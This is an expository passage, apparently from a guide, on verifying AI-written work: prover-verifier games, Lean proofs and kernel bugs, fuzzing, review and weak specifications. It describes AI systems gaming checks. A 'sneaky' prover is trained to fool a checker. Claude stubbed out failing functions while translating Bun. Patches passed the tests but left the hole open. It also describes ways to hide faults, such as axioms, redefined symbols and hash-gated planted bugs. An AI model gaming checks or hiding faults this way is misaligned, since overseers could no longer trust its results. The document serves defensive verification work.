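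Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models solving grade-school math problems. They trained one large model in two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". It earned rewards for solutions that convinced a much smaller checker, provided they were correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. After each round, they trained a new checker on examples that included the latest solutions.

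People also judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. When training rewarded only correct final answers, the model's solutions became harder for people to check. With the game, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately as the rounds went on, even though the training had used only a model as the checker.

This made the model less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it got about 60% of answers right, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. They avoid the loss by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form. On a similar set of problems, their pair was right 56.9% of the time, nearly matching the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the original game reached 22.3%. They note that their version of the original game gave the model no room to reason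 before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), a verifier could question a prover over several rounds. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its description, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. A better training method then greatly improved the lone verifier as well, so the questions may not account for all of the improvement.

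The theorems for these methods describe a perfect solution to the game, but training finds only an approximate one, so nobody can bound the false-accept rate against every prover. Kirchner and colleagues also needed training problems with known answers, and they used only one fairly easy set. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their method doesn't guarantee safety, and that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

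### Signs that an AI is exploiting its checker

A verifier can watch for exploitation with a small set of problems whose answers come from a trusted source, which the AI must not see in training. Several signs suggest that the false-accept rate has risen:

- The checker's scores keep rising while accuracy on the trusted problems stays flat or falls.
- Wrong answers to the trusted problems score as high as right ones.
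- Accepted answers often fail a second check that the AI has never been able to practise on.
- The checker accepts answers to impossible problems, such as a request to prove a false statement.
- Accepted answers are poor in ways the checker doesn't measure. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, wrong programs that passed the tests were also worse at following instructions about names, comments and length.
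- The verdict changes when someone shortens or rewords an answer without changing its content.

If any of these appear, the verifier should measure the false-accept rate again on the AI's recent wrong answers. Retraining the checker on those answers can help, but a small checker may need several rounds. Kirchner and colleagues gave new models a fixed amount of training to fool their checkers. After one round of retraining, these attacks no longer worked on a checker one-hundredth the size of the prover, but some still worked on a checker one-thousandth the prover's size until the fourth round.

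## Checking mathematics

Mathematicians normally write proofs for other mathematicians and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. Checking such a proof takes an expert's time, and experts miss errors. A formal proof includes every step, in a language with rules exact enough that a computer can check the proof. It is a certificate, often a very long one, and its validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

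A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explains that only a small part of the software, the kernel, has to be trusted. The kernel checks the finished proof, so everything that helped to write it can be unreliable. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library that human experts review. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

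Until recently, this kind of certificate took too much work for most people to produce. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that an AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model formalise their own papers. Someone who receives a proof from an AI can now reasonably ask for a Lean version too.

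The Lean version needs some checking of its own. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user, and it tells readers to treat unreviewed AI proofs as malicious. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives four questions to ask:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
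2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Computers can answer the last three. The first usually needs a person.

### Reading the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy this equation when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right at first glance:

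`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This means "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ". The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as meaningful. Requiring *a* and *b* to be positive would fix the statement.

This mistake does little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof and the AI would fail to supply one. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the corrected statement also required *c* to be at least *a* + *b*. It would then be true for a trivial reason, since

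*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ < (*a* + *b*)ⁿ ≤ *c*ⁿ.

Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who overlooked the extra condition would believe that the AI had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

Definitions can hide similar problems. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the smallest natural number *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's standard function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. An AI can therefore define this non-existent number in Lean and prove theorems about it.

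The amount of reading varies widely. *Small undecidable groups and unrecognizable 4-manifolds* (2026) has a formal proof of about 28,000 lines, but it states its three main theorems in fewer than 80. At a minute per line, an expert could read those statements in less than an hour and 20 minutes.

The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, because Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups. Reading those lines at a minute each would take about 93 hours. Buzzard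 hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the AI had defined a sporadic group incorrectly, so that the real one was missing from the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. The proof doesn't rule out a family defined too loosely, though, because a list with extra groups can still include every simple group.

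Relying on another AI to check that a formal translation is faithful to the original is risky. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project in which Meta reported translating 26 textbooks into Lean and used mostly AI models to check the translations. Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who went through that book concluded that none of those formalisations was accurate.

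Software can still make the reading easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the original mathematics paper and marks any that the paper leaves implicit. The paper's author can then confirm the statement one assumption at a time without reading the Lean proof.

### Compiling the code and comparing statements

To compile Lean code, a computer runs it and builds the full proof. This can be dangerous if an untrusted AI wrote the code, because in theory it could delete the user's files. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. His own machine quickly ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and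 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean code that compiles may still not prove the statement the person read. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and add axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. An AI could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. It could also change the meaning of a symbol in the statement.

A tool called comparator guards against this. The verifier writes a "challenge" file that contains the trusted statement without a proof, and the AI supplies a "solution" file. The verifier also lists the axioms the solution may use. The sample settings from Lean allow the axiom of choice and two technical axioms, one about when two statements count as equal and one about treating related objects as equal. Comparator accepts the solution only if it proves the same statement, with the same definitions, using only those axioms.

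*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of research problems, counts a problem as solved only if comparator and a second checker both accept the proof. If an AI proves the opposite of the expected answer, the organisers set the problem aside and review its statement, because such a proof is often a sign of an error in the statement.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered Buzzard's four questions and certified the proof as correct.

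The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. In words, the Lean version is:

*If the zeta function is zero at* s*, and* s *is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number* n*, and* s *is not 1, then the real part of* s *is ½.*

The first exception excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formula has *n* + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the detail that made the Fermat statement wrong. The second exception excludes 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it a value. A number theorist can check all this in a few minutes, whereas reading the proof nonstop at a minute per line would take 32 years.

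Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical copies of the finished proof. To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, the community wrote the theorem's statement in a file that imported only Mathlib. Checks with Comparator and a second tool showed that this statement matched the one Alpöge's code proved. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, working from an exported data file, which couldn't run malicious code.

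*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports how long some of these checks took. A checker called nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 threads (streams of work that a computer runs in parallel), or about 37 hours of processor time. Another, con-leche, took just over 3 minutes on 64 threads, or about 3.5 hours of processor time. By comparison, the log of the Pythagorean triples proof took 16,000 hours. Anyone can download the exported proof and repeat the con-leche check, but it needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have.

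One checker, the version of con-leche that came with Lean, could not evaluate the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition that the proof used. Sutherland notes that this was not a rejection, and a newer version accepted the proof.

### When the kernel is wrong

The answer to Buzzard's fourth question is only as reliable as the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 3 gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

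The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the bug could have let the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

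The bug was in the code that processes certain complicated definitions. If a definition included information it never used, the kernel could discard that information before checking it, so a proof could hide an invalid expression there. Nanoda, which a different programmer wrote in a different language, did check that part. But Kumar had used a week-old version of nanoda, which wrongly accepted the hidden expression because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied the kernel's method for these definitions.

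In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Other proof assistants, such as HOL Light, build complicated definitions from a few basic rules outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had found more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson's second point, although the bugs came from a deliberate search, not from a proof someone had tried to pass off as valid. It doesn't answer his first point, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the logic a checker has to implement.

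They have also added kernels with their own proofs of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude wrote under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. This proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking method. However, the official kernel checked the proof, so the two kernels aren't completely independent.

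A fault in the software that compiles con-leche could still make it accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. The same fault is very unlikely to affect both programs. The extra assurance doesn't make checking slower, since con-leche needs about 30% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

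Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. But a verifier who doesn't trust the AI can't rely on that. Checking a proof with current versions of several kernels takes little effort, and an invalid proof would have to get past all of them.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as the work of an internal model. Buzzard counted 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

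OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, which Buzzard still considers impressive. A reader who confirmed that the code compiled but didn't compare its theorem with the paper's could easily think a computer had checked the whole conjecture.

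For many of the other results, nobody had systematically gone through the four questions by mid-November. Buzzard had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, but because a single mistake led to all three withdrawals, they are weak evidence of how often the papers without Lean code are wrong. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level.

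Lean would have stopped this error from spreading unnoticed. To build on the first paper's result, the other two papers would have needed either to include a valid proof of it or to list it as an assumption. An audit of the axioms and the theorem's conditions would have revealed that assumption.

### Whether the code matches the written argument

Papers like OpenAI's usually contain a written proof for people and a Lean proof for the computer. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written one is correct. They gave ChatGPT a true statement about

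*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1,

which is that this expression is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They also gave it a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression equals 1, but the supposed factorisation equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

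They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper claims that knowing four extra derivatives of one function is enough to control another, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different methods to reach different bounds on the same quantity.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Their objection therefore matters little to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but more to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof or use one of its intermediate results. That mathematician can instead use the version in the Lean code, with five derivatives, because the kernel has checked it.

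Translating the Lean proof back into English would give a more faithful explanation, but someone would have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can always translate mathematical writing faithfully, because no AI can always tell whether a definition refers to anything. As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works on every text, but an author can still check the translation of a particular paper, and a translator can decline an unclear passage or ask what it means.

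### Proof as a social process

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to students, found simpler versions and used the result elsewhere, not because of formal logic. The three thought that proofs of program correctness were too long and boring for anyone to read, so they would never go through this social process and wouldn't deserve the same trust.

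No one could read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but no one has to, because a kernel now checks every step more reliably than readers did. People still have to discuss the statement, the definitions and the checking software. Many experts had examined the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. The definitions of the sporadic groups haven't had that attention yet, so De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's concern still applies to them.

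The social process can also leave doubts that a computer can settle. Lean (2026) recounts that Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, still had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin formalised the proof and found that it needed only minor corrections. The team also simplified it without fully understanding it, using the Lean proof assistant to keep track of the details.

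Benjamin Friedman makes a newer version of the objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority. A mathematician who tries and fails to refute a claim also builds an intuition for why it is true, which they don't get from accepting a certificate.

Friedman is right about what the mathematician misses, but the certificate is more than an "appeal to authority" because a sceptic can read the statement, rerun the check or write a new checker. Lean's developers encourage people to write new checkers with a public test suite, which ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Breitner counted 36 checkers there in early December.

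### Proofs written only in prose

If an AI supplies only a written proof, a human expert or an AI grader has to check it. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) tested a grader that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds no error in any reading. People then judged 600 of the proofs, which covered six university subjects.

| Readings that found no error | Share of all proofs | Share of these that people accepted |
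|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% |

If the people were right, the grader accepts about 79% of correct proofs and 7% of incorrect ones. These rates work fairly well here, where almost half the proofs were correct. If only one proof in ten were correct, as might happen with hard research problems, about 45% of the proofs the grader accepted would be wrong.

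Requiring all the readings to agree reduces false accepts but rejects more correct proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the same trade-off between unanimous and majority votes. It also found that the best cheap models agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts as well as leading models did, at 1–10% of the cost. Repeated readings therefore needn't be expensive.

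Combining grades from different models can also help. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), AI graders scored 90 proofs from 0 to 7. Single grades from a Nemotron model had a correlation of 0.56 with human grades. Averaging five grades from that model raised the correlation to 0.73, and combining its grades with those from Gemini models raised it above 0.8. Two versions of Gemini differed by an average of 0.34 points on the same proofs, so scores from different graders aren't directly comparable.

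Research proofs are harder to grade. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports a procedure that cut one model's false accepts on written research-level proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. But the model then rejected more correct proofs, and its overall agreement with people didn't improve.

These studies all treat human grades as correct, although experts can disagree or miss errors. A verifier who has only one expert might ask the AI to formalise the step that seems most doubtful. A formal proof of that step would let the expert focus on the rest of the argument.

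### Whether a theorem matters

A proof checker's kernel accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It doesn't test whether a theorem is interesting, and mathematicians have no written test for that either. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release included apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models had produced that ranking.

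A valid proof may also fail to explain why its theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September 2026 declaration, started by 25 Fields Medalists, that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians cared about the Riemann hypothesis partly because they hoped its proof would contain ideas they could use elsewhere. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, they said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

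An AI can also write an explanation of a formal proof, but a reader may find it convincing even if it has little to do with the proof. One way to test the explanation is to use its main idea to prove a different theorem and have a kernel check the new proof. If this works, the idea is useful, but mathematicians still have to decide whether it helps them understand the original theorem.

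## Checking software

Suppose an AI writes a pair of programs, one that compresses files and one that restores them. The main requirement is simply that restoring a compressed file gives back the original, for every possible file. But Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide this for every pair of programs the AI might send. Developers instead choose from five kinds of check, which the table orders roughly by how much passing each one establishes.

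| Check | What a pass shows | What it misses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program is right on the inputs tried | Faults on any other input | Always, because they cost almost nothing to run again |
| Random inputs | Millions of inputs broke no rule | Rare faults, and wrong answers that break no rule | The program reads files or messages from strangers |
| Comparison with an older program | The two agree on the inputs tried | Faults they share | Someone is replacing a program that works |
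| Review by people or models | The reviewer found nothing wrong | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | Some requirements aren't in any test |
| Proof | A stated property holds for every input | Anything the statement leaves out | One failure would be very expensive, and the property is easy to state |

### Running tests

Someone might test the compression programs by compressing and decompressing 50 files, including an empty one, a photograph and a file that is already compressed, and checking that each is unchanged. Writing these tests might take an afternoon, and running them takes seconds.

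Passing tests is weaker evidence that software works when the AI kept revising it until it passed. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to make its database faster and accepts any version that passes the tests. Saving records to disk is slow, so the agent could keep them only in memory. If each test writes a record and reads it back a moment later, the new version passes them all and runs several times faster, but it loses every record when the computer restarts. A test that writes records, cuts the power and then reads them back would catch this, but only if someone thinks to include it.

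Claude took a similar shortcut in May 2026 while translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that when asked to get every part of the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote suspiciously long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

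Code can also pass its tests when a maintainer, the person responsible for a project's code, should reject it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security holes in real software. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the hole and didn't wrongly change anything else. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the possible attacks, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying fault. These repairs were unusually complex, and newer models may do better, so the result doesn't show how often maintainers would reject routine AI code.

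### Trying random inputs

Random input testing, or fuzzing, runs the program on millions of generated inputs. Nobody can write down the right answer for each, so the verifier needs a rule that must hold on every run. "The program must not crash" works for almost any program. For a compression program, "the decompressed file must equal the original" is a much stronger rule and just as easy to test.

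Testing software on generated inputs mainly takes computing time. Since the translation, Bun's developers have run 100 billion such inputs through its parsers, the parts that read code and data files. Sumner says this led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Fuzzing works well against accidental mistakes. If a fault affects one input in a million, the chance that ten million random inputs all miss it is about 1 in 22,000. Like a fixed set of tests, fuzzing is much weaker against a planted fault. If the program misbehaves only when a file starts with one particular sequence of eight bytes, the chance that any of 100 billion random files starts with that sequence is about 1 in 180 million.

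Many fuzzers do better than chance by keeping any input that reaches a new part of the code and varying it. If the program compares the eight bytes one at a time, such a fuzzer can find them one at a time, trying at most 256 values for each. But the author can prevent this by having the program compare a hash of the bytes instead, because a partly correct guess then looks no different from a completely wrong one.

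Fuzzing also misses faults that break no general rule, such as when an online shop shows one customer another customer's order but doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs, meaning violations of an unwritten rule about how the software should work. Automated tools rarely detect them. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

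### Using an older program as the standard

If an older program already works, the verifier can run it and the AI's program on the same inputs and investigate any difference in their outputs. This needs no written specification, and the inputs can be random.

The translation of Bun used the old program slightly differently, by running its tests on the new version. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so Sumner had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate the code into Rust file by file, changing its behaviour as little as possible. The old tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs, so they worked on the new version unchanged.

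On Linux, the suite made about 1.4 million checks in 60,624 tests. After 11 days and about $165,000 of AI usage, the new version passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner says nobody had skipped or deleted a test, and confirmed by hand that the tests were running. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do the same work.

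The new version still had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both updated a list of files and checked the result. The Zig version ran that line in every build, but Rust leaves such lines out of the build for users, so the update stopped happening for them but still worked in the developers' debugging build. Another mistake cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

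Claude also copied at least one error from the original program, which counted one place too far in a list. A translation that matches the old program perfectly will have all its faults, so this kind of check can show only that the new program is no worse.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so it helps that outsiders can examine the result. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files. This indicates that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Widespread use exposes faults that affect many people, but it wouldn't reveal a fault that a hostile author had designed to affect a single target.

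### Review by people and models

The translation added just over a million lines to Bun. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,400 hours to read them. Sumner read parts of the new code beside the old and left the rest to copies of Claude, with at least two reviewing the work of each copy that wrote code. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, they noticed that the program freed memory that an operating-system library was still using. That code had compiled without errors and looked plausible.

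Reviewers from the same model family tend to share blind spots, so it helps to add a different kind of check. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to find security holes in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the AI system BigSleep found 45 holes and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, and the overlap was 25%. This comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments on holes reported since 2023 found roughly 60%. By either measure, each tool found many holes that the other couldn't, and Groß recommends using both.

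As in Leike's codebase example, the verifier can confirm a reported fault by running an input that triggers it. A review that finds nothing is much harder to evaluate, unless someone has measured how often that reviewer misses faults in similar code.

### Proving that a program never crashes

A proof can cover every input, but until recently, writing one took too much expert work for most software. seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code, and it took years to produce a computer-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use.

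The project started from existing fuzz tests. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Its tests have entry points, small programs that pass generated data to a library so that the fuzzer can see whether anything goes wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how the project turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without any of the following:

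- a crash
- a memory-safety error, such as reading memory that belongs to something else
- a failed assertion, which is a check that the programmers wrote into the code

A fuzzer might try billions of inputs. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

Claude wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, whose kernel checked them. They run to well over 100 million lines, but nobody has to read them. The work took a few weeks, and Claude found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. For a library that needed a patch, the proof covers only the patched version, so people who still run the old one have no guarantee.

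The theorems also assume a simplified computer, where the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a RISC-V processor under a mathematical model of Linux. Most laptops and phones have other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. A library may also contain code that its entry points never reach. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For example, a decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy the theorem.

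EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for code that needed no changes, along with the specifications Claude couldn't prove and the parts of the system users have to trust. Anyone can then rerun the proofs and examine the assumptions.

### What a proof about compiled code rests on

All these theorems are about compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out. A proof about the source code would also depend on the compiler being free of bugs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for also proving theorems about compiled code on x86, the type of processor in many laptops and servers. x86 instructions are harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V instructions, but a proof about them covers programs that far more people run.

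In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) went beyond crashes to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, using the instructions of the Arm processors found in most phones. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read that user's earlier messages. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs that the software met the approved specifications.

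The roughly 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. At a minute per line, an expert could read the trusted part in about 430 hours, while the proofs would take about 108,000 hours, or more than 50 working years.

Anything outside the theorem can still fail. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a Lean-verified version of *zlib*, a widely used compression library. The fuzzing found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. The proof didn't rule out this error because it covered only the compression code. Fuzzing a verified program is still worthwhile because it also tests the software the program depends on.

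### Specifications that accept useless programs

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but isn't reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean many different things. A valid proof can guarantee almost nothing useful if the specification is too weak.

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that each number in the output must be no larger than the next:

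`for every i: output[i] ≤ output[i + 1]`

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI could easily prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output have the same elements as the input. If that means only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, so the specification has to require that each number appear equally often in both.

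The compression requirement has a similar gap, because a program that copies files without shrinking them always gives back the original. No program can shorten every file and still restore them all, so the requirement can't be that every file gets shorter. For example, there are eight three-bit files but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty file, so two of the eight would share a compressed version and the program couldn't restore both. The verifier can prove that files always come back intact, but has to measure how much they shrink on a sample of files.

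In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that a single "verified" label combines: whether the verification software accepted the proof, whether the proof is tied to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. To study the first two, they followed an earlier team's method and had Claude Opus 4.7 make ten attempts at each of a set of simple programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier.

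| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, with any stated condition on the result | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of those accepted, with a condition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs therefore stated no condition on their results. The verifier had still proved some things, such as that the programs halt. But the method wrote its examples of correct behaviour as statements that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The figures in the last row are harder to interpret, because a program can state a good condition without referring to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues say that a missing reference doesn't make a proof empty.

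Their own system rejects any proof without such a reference. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. The most likely explanation is that some specifications didn't fully state what the problem required, although a fault in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could have the same effect. In one of their examples, a program has to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets the specification.

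A specification can also assume something impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI made *x* a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, a proof that a payment system handles "every valid order" would guarantee nothing if the specification's definition of a valid order excluded every order.

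People can test a specification much as they test a program. For sorting, the verifier could take the input 3, 1, 2 and try four outputs: the sorted list, the original list, an empty list, and a list containing only 1 and 2. A good specification accepts only the first. Vempaty and colleagues recommend a similar check, which turns the specification into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. Asking another model to read the specification is less reliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

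### When the proof is about a copy

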